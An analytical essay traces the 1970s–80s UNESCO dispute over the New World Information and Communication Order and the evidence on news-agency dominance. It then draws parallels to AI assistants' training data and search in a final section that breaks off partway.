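# Lessons from the fight over global news flows for concentrated access to knowledge through AI assistants

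## The dispute over world news, from the first news agencies to 1989

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a programme of reform that governments of the Global South pursued in the 1970s and 1980s at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The Global South, called the "Third World" in texts of the time, means the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. These governments complained that four Western news agencies decided what the world knew about their countries, and even what their own citizens knew about neighbouring countries. The big four were Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse (AFP) in France. The reformers demanded a balanced flow of news, in which poorer countries would report on themselves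 and on others. Their opponents, mainly American publishers and Western governments, defended free flow, the doctrine that no state should obstruct the movement of information across borders, and suspected that "balance" would end in censorship. By 1989 the reformers had lost the argument at UNESCO. Their question about who decides what people know is relevant again now that many people learn about the world from a few AI assistants, most of which come from companies in the United States and China.

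### What a news agency sells

A news agency gathers news and sells it to newspapers, broadcasters, governments and firms, which choose what to use. *The Creation of European News* (Tworek, 2013) describes the agency as a wholesaler and the newspaper as a retailer that turns short telegrams into articles for a particular public. Ordinary readers see the agency only as a credit line on a story, if they notice it at all.

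News is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what it is worth before they hear it, and once they have heard it they have no reason to pay. *How They Made News Pay* (Bakker, 2014) takes this paradox from the economist Kenneth Arrow and traces how the agencies of the 1840s and 1850s got around it by selling subscriptions. Newspapers, banks and insurance companies paid in advance for everything an agency would send, trusting its past record. The price depended partly on what the customer could afford, so provincial papers in Britain paid far less than London ones. The agencies also mixed dull items with exciting ones in a single package, in which each subscriber could find the few that mattered to its business.

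That explains the agencies' income but not why there were so few of them. Salaried correspondents, leased telegraph lines and offices cost about the same whether an agency has fifty customers or five hundred. As demand for news grew through the nineteenth century, profits should have grown faster than costs and attracted new firms, but few entered and fewer lasted. Bakker argues that the established agencies spent their extra revenue on quality, adding cities, subjects and better reporters, because customers paid well for it. The *New York Herald* offered $500 for each hour by which it got important European news before its rivals. A newcomer had to match much of an existing network before it had anything worth selling. Bakker thinks other factors also mattered. Telegraph lines were scarce and expensive at first, governments favoured their national agencies, newspapers that owned an agency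 had little reason to buy from another, and the big agencies had an agreement among themselves.

### Three agencies divide the world

The parties to that agreement were Havas of Paris, Reuters of London and Wolff's Telegraphisches Bureau of Berlin. AustLit's *News Agencies* dates a first division of territory to 1859. The treaty that set the lasting pattern followed on 17 January 1870, and Geppert's *National Expectations and Transnational Infrastructure* (2017) sets out its terms from a copy in the Reuters archive. Each agency had exclusive rights in its own territory. The three exchanged their news, and the recipient paid only the telegraph fee. Reuters could therefore offer its customers only the agency news from Germany that Wolff sent it, and Wolff depended on Reuters in the same way for news from Britain.

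The agencies' territories followed the empires. Reuters took the British Empire, the Far East, and the Netherlands with its colonies. Havas took France and its colonies and the Romance-speaking Mediterranean. Wolff, whose country had few business links overseas, settled for Germany, Scandinavia, St Petersburg and Moscow. Reuters and Havas shared the Ottoman Empire, Egypt and Belgium, while Switzerland, Austria-Hungary and the Danubian principalities stayed open to all. In 1874 and 1876 Reuters and Havas divided much of what remained, with China and Japan going to Reuters and South America to Havas. No South American or Chinese party took part in either deal.

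The three agencies were less global than they advertised. Geppert notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America lacked the telegraph lines and local correspondents to supply them with news, and remained blank on their maps. The agencies' power over opinion was also limited. Nalbach's *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance* argues that they had near-monopolies over telegraphic news across overseas empires, all of South America, and even Russia and Japan, but that their dependence on state-owned telegraph lines, cheap part-time sources and news exchanged with one another made it hard for them to promote a particular view. Nalbach therefore fully credits them only with control over the supply of news, not over how it was interpreted.

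Smaller agencies each dealt with just one of Reuters, Havas and Wolff. They could influence the news that agency received from them, but they had no say in how the system as a whole worked. AP became a party to the cartel's contracts from 1893. After the First World War, Reuters and Havas confined Wolff to German territory, and from 1924 they invited Europe's national agencies to regular conferences. Tworek shows that these meetings gave small countries real influence. In 1930, for example, proposals by the director of the Latvian agency led to a rule that kept propaganda out of one class of telegram. Agencies outside Europe were not invited, including Japan's Kokusai, which had a contract with the two leading agencies.

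### Free flow becomes a principle

The cartel did not outlast the Second World War, and Americans had been among its chief critics. After the First World War, Kent Cooper of AP had gone to Paris to ask the peacemakers for a treaty clause guaranteeing press freedom worldwide. According to TIME's *The Press*, he found few allies besides Colonel Edward House, President Wilson's adviser. During the next war he proposed free exchange of news as a principle of any future peace, and this time officials in Washington agreed. In 1944 the poet Archibald MacLeish told senators considering his nomination to a State Department post that peace would last if the peoples of the world knew the facts about one another. His statement, reprinted in MountainRunner's *The basic right upon which freedom rests* (2015), treats exchange of information between peoples as press freedom extended to international relations.

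The free-flow doctrine also had a commercial motive. The Swedish media scholar Carlsson, in *From NWICO to global governance of the information society*, traces the doctrine to the last stage of the war, when Americans foresaw a world without colonial barriers, open to an expanding American economy in which information would be a leading sector. According to the German-language essay *Die Mass Media Declaration 1978*, the large agencies, including AP under Cooper and United Press, the forerunner of UPI, had a vital economic interest in free flow. The two motives are hard to separate. Cooper's attack on the cartel served both his belief about peace and the interests of AP, which the cartel had kept out of foreign markets, and he may not have seen any conflict between them.

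The UN and UNESCO quickly adopted the principle of free flow. UNESCO's constitution of 1945 referred to the "free flow of ideas by word and image". In December 1946 the UN General Assembly called for a conference on freedom of information, on a motion by Carlos Romulo of the Philippines, which had become independent five months earlier. The Assembly defined that freedom as the right to gather, transmit and publish news "anywhere and everywhere without fetters". The conference met in Geneva in March and April 1948 and produced three draft conventions, including one to protect the work of foreign correspondents and one on an international right of correction. That December, Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers".

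Carlsson remembers this as a time of consensus, but Canham's *International Freedom of Information* describes bitter debates with the Soviet side. His account is useful because he edited the *Christian Science Monitor*, sat in the US delegation at Geneva and wrote in 1949, when the quarrels were fresh. He thought the 1946 resolution could pass only because the same words meant different things to different governments. The three American agencies, which still included the smaller International News Service, had by then become "the chief purveyors of news in the whole world", he wrote. He was proud of this but noticed that Soviet attacks on the Western press found an audience partly because poorer countries already resented the large agencies, a resentment that had majority support twenty-five years later.

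### From Algiers to Colombo, 1973 to 1976

Between 1948 and the early 1970s, dozens of colonies became states and joined the UN, where they could vote. The West first felt the effect at UNESCO. In 1972, by Carlsson's count, a Soviet proposal on principles for satellite broadcasting passed there by 55 votes to 7, with 22 abstentions. The United States voted against it. The following year, the oil-exporting countries showed that producers of a raw material could make rich countries pay more for it, and poorer countries began to demand a New International Economic Order, which would rewrite the terms of trade, aid and investment. The demand for a new information order grew out of this one.

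It came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that formally belonged to neither Cold War bloc. At their fourth summit, in Algiers in 1973, the heads of state declared that imperialism reached into culture and society as well as politics and economics, and called for "concerted action in the field of mass communication". Urho Kekkonen, president of capitalist and neutral Finland, had made a similar complaint that May, when he told a symposium on television that the world suffered from "communication imperialism". The Tunisian government later used the symposium's papers to prepare a meeting of its own.

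That meeting, a symposium on information in Tunis in March 1976, was the first to speak of an international order in this field. Participants resolved to bring about the "decolonisation of information". In July the movement's information ministers met in New Delhi, where they set up a pool through which their national news agencies would exchange reports, and adopted a declaration. In August the summit in Colombo endorsed the declaration and resolved that a new order in information was as vital as a new economic one. The movement then had 87 members, more than half the membership of the UN. Much of this chronology comes from Nordenstreng's *The New World Information and Communication Order*. Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar, observed the Tunis meeting for his government, helped to negotiate at UNESCO in 1977, and still defends the cause.

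The New Delhi Declaration is the best short statement of the case. The ministers held that the means of communication were concentrated in a few countries, and that most others passively received what those few sent out. As a result, they argued, a handful of people at a few news agencies decided "what should be known, and how it should be made known", and the peoples of the world saw each other, and even themselves, through those agencies' reports. The ministers called this a legacy of colonialism, like economic dependence, and held that it slowed political and economic growth. They also objected to the free flow of information on these terms. Where a few own the means of communication, they argued, freedom of information amounts to the "freedom of these few to propagate information in the manner of their choosing", and everyone else loses the right to inform and to be informed objectively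 and accurately. Finally, they complained that the international media had played down or misrepresented the non-aligned countries' work for peace and independence.

Nordenstreng finds three challenges to the liberal theory of the press in this text. It implies that an unregulated market in news ends in monopoly, that a right to inform means little to people without the equipment and staff to use it, and that news should meet a standard of objectivity and accuracy. The third caused the trouble, because somebody has to judge whether news is accurate, and the people complaining in New Delhi were ministers of information. Carlsson, who is sympathetic to the reformers and thinks research bore out their complaints about imbalance, also records that the state controlled many of the media in their countries. An editor in New York or London could accept everything the text said about concentration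 and still fear how such ministers would use the remedy.

The reformers' programme was known as the four Ds. As Carlsson defines them, democratisation meant a more equal flow of information between countries. Decolonisation meant self-determination, national independence and respect for cultural identity. Demonopolisation meant limits on the activities of transnational communications companies. Development covered national communication policies, better infrastructure, training for journalists, and cooperation between neighbouring countries. Rich countries could support development with money and expertise without giving up anything else, and Western diplomats soon steered the discussion towards it.

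### The MacBride Commission and Belgrade, 1976 to 1980

The argument reached UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi in autumn 1976 through a Soviet-sponsored draft declaration on the mass media. Western governments objected mainly to an article suggesting that states were responsible for what their media did abroad. American publishers had by then founded the World Press Freedom Committee to fight the whole programme. Other Americans preferred to negotiate, and a report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee predicted that a new information order would come whether or not Washington wanted it. With the conference close to breakdown, UNESCO's Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, proposed a compromise. Delegates shelved the draft for two years (a much-altered text passed in 1978), and M'Bow appointed a commission to study communication problems in general. Nordenstreng calls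 this a clever tactical move to avoid a crisis.

The International Commission for the Study of Communication Problems started work in December 1977. UNESCO's *The MacBride Report* (1980) describes its mandate as studying "the totality" of communication problems in modern societies. Seán MacBride, an Irish politician and Nobel Peace Prize winner, chaired the commission. The fifteen other members included the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez; Hubert Beuve-Méry, founder of *Le Monde*; the American journalist Elie Abel; Sergei Losev of the Soviet agency TASS; and Mochtar Lubis, an Indonesian editor who had spent years in prison under President Sukarno. Mustapha Masmoudi, the Tunisian information minister who had hosted the Tunis symposium, gave the commission a working paper on the new order. Betty Zimmerman of Canada, who replaced the ailing Marshall McLuhan, was the only woman. Eight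 of the sixteen members came from the Global South, two from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and the rest from Western countries and Japan.

In 1980 the MacBride Commission delivered *Many Voices, One World*. Its members agreed that news flows were unbalanced, that countries' means of communication were very unequal, and that this was unacceptable. They made 82 recommendations and argued for a "right to communicate", which combined the rights to inform, to be informed, to privacy and to take part in public communication. They did not agree on what a new world information and communication order was, though the phrase was in the report's subtitle. Carlsson observes that they seldom said who should act, addressed most of their advice to poor countries, and discussed transnational companies in very general terms. The members may not have been able to agree on anything more specific.

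M'Bow left the recommendations off the agenda when UNESCO's General Conference met in Belgrade later that year. Delegates instead negotiated a resolution and adopted it by consensus. The United States, then still under President Carter, joined the consensus. The resolution's eleven points are the fullest definition of NWICO that any UN body ever agreed on. They include an end to imbalances, action against the harmful effects of monopolies "public or private", a plurality of sources, freedom of the press, a freedom for journalists "inseparable from responsibility", and the right of each nation to inform the world about its own interests and values. The bargaining shows in the wording, under which the new order "could be based, among other considerations" on those eleven points but "should be based" on the principles of international law in the UN Charter.

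Nordenstreng considers the latter clause the most important part, because it brought the mass media within the reach of international law. Carlsson gives more weight to what had been dropped along the way. The resolution contains nothing on independence or self-determination, and the non-aligned countries were gravely disappointed with it. She also finds it remarkable that so much of their case survived in a text that Western governments accepted. The most concrete passages concerned development. The same conference created an aid programme for communication, which Western governments welcomed as their own idea.

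### Withdrawal, 1981 to 1989

The truce was short. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. That year the World Press Freedom Committee helped convene a conference at Talloires in France, where participants issued a declaration against UNESCO's plans for the media. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed in 1985. The US government named NWICO among its reasons, along with UNESCO's management and politics, and scholars still disagree about how much NWICO influenced the decision.

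The departures hurt UNESCO's budget and weakened M'Bow, who soon lost his post. The reformers' position was also failing, because the oil exporters had lost much of their hold on the market and some were at war with one another. According to Carlsson, no poor country could campaign for the new order while asking for more aid from the governments that opposed it. In 1989 UNESCO's General Conference took NWICO off its agenda, and the organisation returned to its doctrine of free flow. Nordenstreng recalls that for some years afterwards people at UNESCO were not supposed to use the term NWICO.

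### Why the question returns, and how to judge a remedy

An AI assistant is a chat system that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce language from an enormous quantity of text. For many people it is becoming a default intermediary, the service they turn to first, without comparing alternatives, when they want to know something. A few companies make the assistants that most people use. Someone in Dakar or Dhaka who asks about events in their own country may therefore get an answer that depends on choices made in California or Hangzhou about which texts the model learned from, which sites its search tool favours and what it should avoid. The New Delhi ministers objected to seeing themselves through the medium of a few foreign suppliers, and much the same objection applies here. The economics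 also seem similar, since training a leading model, like building a worldwide network of correspondents, costs a great deal before the first customer pays. However, an editor could leave out or rewrite an agency's dispatch before it reached readers, whereas an assistant's answer goes straight to the person who asked.

Governments, journalists and UN officials tried many remedies for the concentration of news, and most have a counterpart now proposed for AI. Each remedy can be judged by whether anyone built or enacted it, whether people used it, and whether it measurably changed the flow of information or the dependence on a few suppliers. A remedy can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A resolution can pass by consensus and bind nobody, and an agency can send out reports every day that no editor prints. Even a widely used source may leave the pattern unchanged if people use it in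 addition to the old ones. The last test is the hardest to apply because it needs comparable measurements from before and after. Looking back on the dispute, Nordenstreng complained that no one was systematically monitoring the world's flows of communication.

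## What critics said about the news agencies, and what studies found

The complaint that the non-aligned ministers set out in New Delhi combines five claims. A few agencies supply most foreign news. News moves one way, from rich countries to poor ones. Coverage of poor countries is thin and dominated by coups and disasters. People in the Global South see each other, and themselves, as foreigners portray them. The agencies select news that serves their home countries. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Most of them concern things that can be counted, and researchers in many countries began counting them in the mid-1970s.

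### How much of the news came from four agencies

Writers on the dispute often put the big four agencies' share of world news at 80 per cent, and some put it at 95. M.G.G. Pillai, a Malaysian journalist who sympathised with the critics, wrote in Nieman Reports (1983) that the four provided 90 per cent of "the daily wordage of the world", without giving a source. A search turned up no worldwide count behind the 80 or 95 per cent figures.

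The 80 per cent does match a real finding, but one about Latin America. Fernando Reyes Matta examined 16 daily papers in 14 Latin American countries and found that the big four had supplied 80 per cent of the foreign news. His figure appears in UNESCO's *International Flow of Information*, a review of the research that Hamid Mowlana of American University wrote in the early 1980s. Mowlana gathered several such counts:

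| News that the researchers counted | Period | Share from the big agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, in four Norwegian papers | early 1960s | 87% |
| Foreign news in leading papers of India, Kenya, Lebanon, Japan and Norway | 1961 and 1968 | at least half |
| Foreign news in 16 Latin American dailies | 1970s | 80% |
| Foreign stories in Nigerian broadcasting (including film from Visnews, in which Reuters had a stake) | 1977 | 85% |
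| News of other poor countries in 14 Asian papers | 1977 | over three-quarters |
| News of the United States in Canadian papers | 1978 | over 70% |

The share is high in every row, but it depends on what the researcher counted. A paper in Oslo needs an agency more for a war in Congo than for an election in Sweden, so a sample of distant crises will produce a high figure. The table also includes three rich countries, Norway, Japan and Canada. Canadians and Norwegians relied on the agencies about as much as Nigerians did, which suggests that the dependence was not limited to former colonies.

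The 95 per cent may come from word counts, though this is a guess. By Mowlana's figures, the four agencies together sent out 32.85 million words a day around 1980, including 17 million from AP and only 1.5 million from Reuters. Five smaller agencies (one each in West Germany, Italy, Spain and Yugoslavia, plus the Rome-based Inter Press Service) sent out 1.09 million between them. The four therefore produced nearly 97 per cent of the output of these nine. But this calculation leaves out the Soviet agency TASS, China's agency and about a hundred national agencies, and it counts words sent, whether or not they were printed. It would also make AP eleven times as important as Reuters, which seems unlikely for newspapers in Nairobi or Delhi. Atabek (1996), in *The International News Agencies and the New World Information Order*, reports that in 1987 the big four and TASS distributed 46.5 million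 words a day, while five agencies backed by poorer countries distributed 263,000. That puts the large agencies' share above 99 per cent, so the choice of which agencies to leave out can produce almost any percentage in the nineties.

None of this counts against the claim that a few agencies supplied most foreign news. *Many Voices, One Picture*, a 2006 review, lists several studies that confirmed it. In a thesis on whether an agency based in the Global South could enter the world news market, Samarajiwa found a closed oligopoly, as Bakker's account of the costs would suggest. Critics could safely have said that the agencies supplied between half and nearly nine-tenths of foreign news, depending on the newspaper and the subject.

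### The Foreign Images study

*Foreign News in the Media*, published by UNESCO in 1985, was the largest attempt to test the complaint. UNESCO had asked the International Association for Mass Communication Research, a scholarly society, to compare how media around the world presented foreign countries. In 1979, thirteen teams followed the press and broadcasters of 29 countries, for one sample week in some countries and two in others. They used a common form to record how much foreign news each outlet carried and what it consisted of. A second, qualitative part looked at what the coverage was like and what it left out.

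Politics was the leading subject of foreign news nearly everywhere, and media in every part of the world paid most attention to their own region. The amount of foreign news varied a good deal. In *Foreign News in Leading Newspapers of Western and Post-Communist Countries*, Schulz (2001) cites figures from the 1979 data: 55 foreign stories an issue in the Hungarian *Népszabadság*, 50 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, 33 in the *New York Times*, and four a day in the main news bulletin of the American network CBS. He judges that the project justified several of the critics' arguments, but not all.

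Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi, Kaarle Nordenstreng, Robert Stevenson and Frank Ugboajah, who wrote the UNESCO report, could not agree on even that much. In 1984 the *Journal of Communication* ran separate pieces by the first three. Stevenson, an American, called his "Pseudo Debate", and Nordenstreng called his "Bitter Lessons".

Part of the trouble was that, according to the *Background Notes* to a later project, only the American team, which had supplied the data for 17 countries and the four agencies, managed to compare countries with one another. The teams wrote to each other by post, punched their data onto cards and depended on slow mainframe computers. Stevenson and his colleague Donald Shaw published the American analysis in *Foreign News and the New World Information Order* (1984). The US Information Agency, the government body that presented American policy to foreign publics, funded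 them in the year the United States was leaving UNESCO. This doesn't mean the counts were wrong, but the fullest analysis of a UNESCO study came from a team paid by one party to the dispute. Others then used the analysis to support their side. Garner (1985), in *Training Third World Journalists*, a paper for a US State Department seminar, credited the American team's conclusions to "a study funded by UNESCO".

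There was also disagreement about what counting stories can settle. A coder can record that a story is about an election in Ghana, but it is much harder to code whether the story shows Ghana as Ghanaians would recognise it. Mowlana thought the project had produced a useful inventory of foreign news but had been less successful at measuring images, the purpose given in its name.

### Did news move only one way?

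The Norwegian scholar Johan Galtung stated the claim of one-way flow most precisely. He divided the world into a centre and a periphery and made four predictions. Events in the centre would dominate news everywhere. Centre and periphery would exchange news much less equally than centre countries did among themselves. News about the centre would fill more of the foreign pages in the periphery than news about the periphery would in the centre. Peripheral countries would exchange little news with each other, least of all if they were former colonies of different empires.

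The evidence supported the last prediction least. A study of two African newspapers found that news did cross the old colonial borders, although agencies from the centre still supplied most of it. A 1977 study of nine Arab countries found that news from within the region predominated. Garner reports that Stevenson and his colleagues found that 40 to 50 per cent of the news in each region of the Global South came from that region. Another 20 to 25 per cent came from Western Europe, and less from North America. News from other poor regions was among the scarcest, so Galtung was right that Africans read little about Latin America.

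UNESCO's earlier *News Values and Principles of Cross-Cultural Communication* (1980) contradicts the regional finding. It reports that South American dailies gave less than 20 per cent of their news space to Latin America, and that historical links, including colonial ones, shaped the flow far more than distance did. The two results may not measure the same thing, since the Foreign Images teams counted stories and the 1980 figure refers to space. A survey of 19 Pacific island newspapers, described in Wu's *Homogeneity Around the World* (2003), also suggests how both could be right. The newspapers put news of their own region first but gave far more room to their respective "centres" than to any single neighbour.

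Much of the dispute over the direction of news also came from confusing what a story is about with who supplied it. A Cairo newspaper that fills half its foreign pages with Arab affairs may still depend heavily on northern agencies, because its report from Algiers may have come through Paris. Mowlana calls this "round flow": northern correspondents gather news in the South, head offices edit it, and the agencies sell it back. (Studies of the sources behind AI assistants' answers also have to distinguish an answer's subject from its supplier.) The critics were largely right about who supplied the news. Mowlana counted the foreign correspondents stationed in the United States, and found 865 in 1975 and 1,262 in 1981. The countries new to the 1981 list were all in the Global South, but neither list included anyone from sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa.

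Meanwhile, newspapers in rich countries had more foreign news than they wanted. In the early 1950s the International Press Institute found that American newspapers received an average of 80,000 words of foreign news a day and, as Time reported, printed about 3,200. Free flow had brought the news to editors, but they left out 96 per cent of it.

### Coups and earthquakes

Frank Campbell, Guyana's information minister, said that major American dailies carried eleven times as much news from developed countries as from developing ones. He also said that about a quarter of the news from the Global South concerned violence, disasters and other "negative things", compared with less than a tenth of the news from developed countries. Garner quotes Campbell but questions his view, citing the American team's finding that stories on negative topics were much less common than stories on politics, economics,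 military affairs or sport. But the two claims do not really conflict, since a quarter is less than the rest put together. The results also depend heavily on how coders classify stories, as they might count a coup as either politics or violence.

Stevenson and Richard Cole also weakened the claim by finding that bad news predominated in the media of the Global South as well as in the West. A 1982 study of African newspapers had similar results. Editors in the Global South and the West seem to have had much the same idea of what makes a story.

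The best evidence on bad news comes from the 1995 follow-up, which Stevenson and Sreberny-Mohammadi ran together eleven years after their public disagreement. According to the *Background Notes*, people in about 70 countries promised to take part, and 41 sent data from a two-day trial that May. The main study covered two weeks in September 1995. Schulz used it to compare the leading papers of seven Western and seven post-communist countries, counting as negative any story about war, disaster, accident, protest, crime or violence. In all seven Western papers, stories about Africa were more often negative than stories about Western Europe. The shares were 50 per cent against 23 in the *Guardian*, 47 against 26 in *El País*, and 71 against 25 in the Belgian *De Standaard*. Latin America also received little coverage, ranking sixth or last among seven world regions in every Western paper, even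 in *El País*, whose readers share a language with most of the region.

Schulz also considered whether some places simply had more bad news to report. The war in Bosnia pushed the negative share of coverage of central and eastern Europe to between 44 and 73 per cent in the Western papers, so Africa was not the only region reported for its disasters. But papers that merely recorded events should have had similar proportions, and for Africa the negative share ranged from 32 per cent in the *New York Times* to 74 per cent in Vienna's *Der Standard*. Differences in the teams' coding may explain some of that range. None of the fourteen newspapers Schulz studied came from the Global South, so he could not say whether editors there behaved differently.

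Wu took the 1995 results for 44 countries, 29 of them developing, and asked which of nine factors predicted how much news each of 210 countries and territories received. The factors included trade, population, distance, a shared language, colonial ties and the presence of international news agencies. The volume of trade between the two countries was the strongest predictor. Both trade and the presence of agencies mattered in the media of developed and developing countries alike. Population and distance mattered only in the media of developing countries, and the size of the reported country's economy only in those of developed ones. Wu's result makes it hard to blame the agencies alone for thin coverage, since a small country that trades little would probably get little attention whoever ran the agencies. But it does not rule out that they contributed. Agencies open bureaux where customers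 want news, and customers then print more news from places with bureaux, so a regression on a single year's data cannot show which came first.

### Through foreign eyes

Critics complained that people saw nearby countries through foreign eyes. Mail & Guardian (1997), a South African newspaper, recalled that news from Ghana used to go through London before it reached neighbouring Ivory Coast. Campbell said Reuters decided what Guyanese people knew about Trinidad, 350 miles away.

 

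Pillai wrote that Malaysians knew more about Hollywood stars than about neighbouring countries. He recalled that when more than 900 members of an American sect died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, American reporters described a country where people spoke a kind of pidgin and illiteracy was a major problem, although 85 per cent of Guyanese could read. He blamed the agencies' hiring. Reuters' correspondents were mostly British, those of AP and UPI were mostly American, and local recruits seldom worked outside their own country or region. He also noted that Americans had once made similar complaints about Reuters. Kent Cooper of AP had protested that Reuters told the world about lynchings and bizarre crimes and that "nothing creditable to America ever was sent".

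The 1977 count of Asian papers supports the factual half of this complaint, since more than three-quarters of their copy about other poor countries came from the big agencies. Hardly anyone tested the other half, which concerns how such copy affected readers' ideas of their neighbours and themselves. Nearly all the studies examined what newspapers and broadcasters carried. Readers in Accra may have absorbed what London reporters wrote about them, or they may equally have discounted it.

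### The editors who chose

Wilbur Schramm, an American scholar who had studied foreign news since the 1950s, produced the finding that most complicated the critics' case. Schramm and Atwood (1981), in *Circulation of News in the Third World*, compared the wires that the big four and China's agency delivered to Asian clients in December 1977 with what 19 Asian dailies in eight languages printed, and then with what readers took in. Schramm had already reported in a 1978 paper that Asian editors received far more stories about developing countries, including far more positive ones, than they published. Asian newsrooms had therefore received much of the good news missing from their papers and left it out.

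The people who selected foreign news for local media were often government employees. Most countries had a national news agency that bought the world services and passed on a selection, and governments owned or part-owned about seven in ten of these agencies. Stevenson and his colleagues concluded that the national agencies also filtered the news. By Garner's account, they chose Western copy over the alternatives because it was more current, less ideological and better written, and often inserted words such as "terrorist" or "liberator" before sending it on. This was awkward for the reformers, because many of the ministers who objected to how others selected news were responsible for agencies that also selected it.

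Mowlana criticized the Asian study because its survey of readers covered only one newspaper, in the Philippines. This matters little for the finding about editors, which does not depend on the survey. Mowlana also said the study took too little account of how closely governments controlled the news entering and leaving many countries. If anything, that control strengthens the case that local authorities were selecting the news. The third criticism, that the study applied Western ideas of what counts as news to Asian papers, is more serious because coders had to judge which stories were "positive".

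Choosing among agency stories does not make a newspaper independent of the agencies. Whitney (1982) found that newspapers ran only about a quarter of the international stories available to them, yet tended to keep the wire's proportions of accidents, crime and human interest. He suggested that wire editors set the mix and newspaper editors followed it. Cleveland Wilhoit and David Weaver compared two American wire services with eleven small dailies in Indiana. They found that the wires favoured conflict in their coverage of developing countries, and that the newspapers favoured it even more. Pillai thought people often blamed the sub-editor unfairly for priorities that came from the agencies. In a Canadian case, the national agency did more than the world agencies to set its customers' international agenda, but Canada could afford a strong national agency.

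On balance, the evidence suggests that the global news agencies decided which events became stories, and that local editors and national agencies had real choice among those stories. They often chose news of their own region and a good deal of bad news.

### Whose interests the selection served

The most serious accusation, that the advanced countries used the news system "to further their own political and economic interests", has the least evidence behind it. Wolfe (1980), in *New Information Order*, quotes it from an African critic, Olasope. Atabek separates a deliberate version of this from an unintended one. In the deliberate version, agencies show Western audiences the misery of other countries so that they will complain less about their own. Atabek thinks this is obvious but offers no documents or testimony. In the unintended version, the agencies earn most of their money from customers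 in rich countries and choose stories those customers want, while their reporters see events as people from their own societies would.

The second account fits what researchers found. One study of American media concluded that the large agencies covered what they thought would interest their home publics. The American team found that most agency reports had no discernible political slant. But that finding does not address complaints about which events the agencies chose to cover, because a neutral report of a coup may still take the place of one about a harvest.

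Commercial interest did not always lead agencies to favour their home country, either. Pillai suspected that Reuters went easy on the Malaysian government because its Kuala Lumpur bureau made good money selling economic information and would not "kill the golden goose". In 1984 Reuters' entire service to news media brought in only 5 per cent of its revenue, by Atabek's figures. The theory that news agencies are instruments of their governments does not easily explain the behaviour of a company that made most of its money selling market prices to traders.

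### What the slogans cost

The critics relied on percentages that nobody could trace, so their opponents could attack the numbers without addressing the concentration itself. Similarly, once researchers had shown that newspapers in Africa and Asia were full of regional news, the whole complaint about "one-way flow" looked refuted, although it was still unclear who had written that news. Garner, summarising the American team, could tell American officials that many of the leading critics' charges had no basis in fact.

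The slogans also drew attention to a single culprit, although a story had to pass a correspondent, an agency desk, often a national agency and finally an editor before anyone read it. Getting more African news into African papers requires knowing at which stage it is lost. If no correspondent covers Ouagadougou, more reporters are needed. If editors discard the news they already receive, a new agency will give them more to discard, and several of the alternative agencies did find that few editors used their copy. Schramm's method of following stories from the wire to the page could have identified the stage in each country at modest cost. Governments argued instead about "balance", for which the Belgrade resolution set no figure, and about a "free flow" in which newsrooms discarded most foreign news.

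It remains unclear whether foreign news coverage changed between 1979 and 1995. Schulz found it almost impossible to compare the two years directly, because few of the countries and outlets were the same and the second study counted whole newspapers, while the first had counted only the general news pages. The *New York Times*, which appears in both studies, averaged 33 foreign stories an issue in 1979 and 38 in 1995. Because the later figure includes business, sport and entertainment, the paper may well have been printing less foreign news in 1995 than in 1979.

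## How AI assistants choose and deliver what people learn

Foreign news in the 1970s passed through several separate organisations before it reached readers, so researchers could compare what one sent with what the next used. An AI assistant's answer also depends on a series of selections: the text the model learned from, the web pages a search returns, the pages the answer draws on, what the answer leaves out, and the app or phone someone reads it on. One company usually controls most of these selections and publishes little about any of them.

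### The text a model learns from

A large language model contains billions of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it continues a piece of text. During training, the developer runs an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The parameters usually capture a fact that appears on thousands of pages but may not capture one that appeared once in a provincial newspaper. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. This affects its tone, the subjects it avoids and how readily it states that it lacks information. The collection of text has an end date, the training cutoff, and without a web search the model has no information about later events.

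The leading companies do not publish these collections, so outsiders have to infer the contents from the answers. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 2,267 Canadian news stories. They switched off web search, described each story in a headline-like sentence and asked the model what it knew. For stories from before the models' training cutoff, 74 per cent of responses showed at least partial knowledge. For later stories, 7 to 11 per cent were accurate. The drop is good evidence that the knowledge came from the training text. Of the responses that showed knowledge, 92 per cent gave no source.

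The test cannot show whose reporting the models had absorbed, which could have been that of the Canadian newspapers, a wire service or Wikipedia. The old agencies may be well represented in training data, because hundreds of websites reprint the same dispatch and any of those copies might be collected. But this is a guess, and developers try to remove duplicates. When asked about events that could not have been in their training data, ChatGPT and Grok often gave confident but invented answers, while Claude more often responded that it did not know. One invented answer was that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates, when it had cut them.

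Governments that control their own press can influence training data too, perhaps without trying. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large quantities of material from China's Publicity Department in open collections of Chinese-language training text. They also showed that commercial models had memorised phrases distinctive of this material, and that the models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Because that difference could have many causes, the team took an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and trained it further on Chinese state media. Its answers about Chinese politics became more favourable.

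This result makes it hard to apply the old complaint directly to AI. The ministers in New Delhi objected to foreign companies describing their countries. In this case, American assistants give Chinese speakers abroad a government's description of itself, perhaps without any of the companies involved intending it.

### What a search brings back

AI assistants search the web for only some questions. According to MediaPost, the marketing-data firm Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on ranged from 15 to 66.3 per cent over its study period, and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. Without a search, an assistant answers from its training data alone, and many people probably don't notice the difference.

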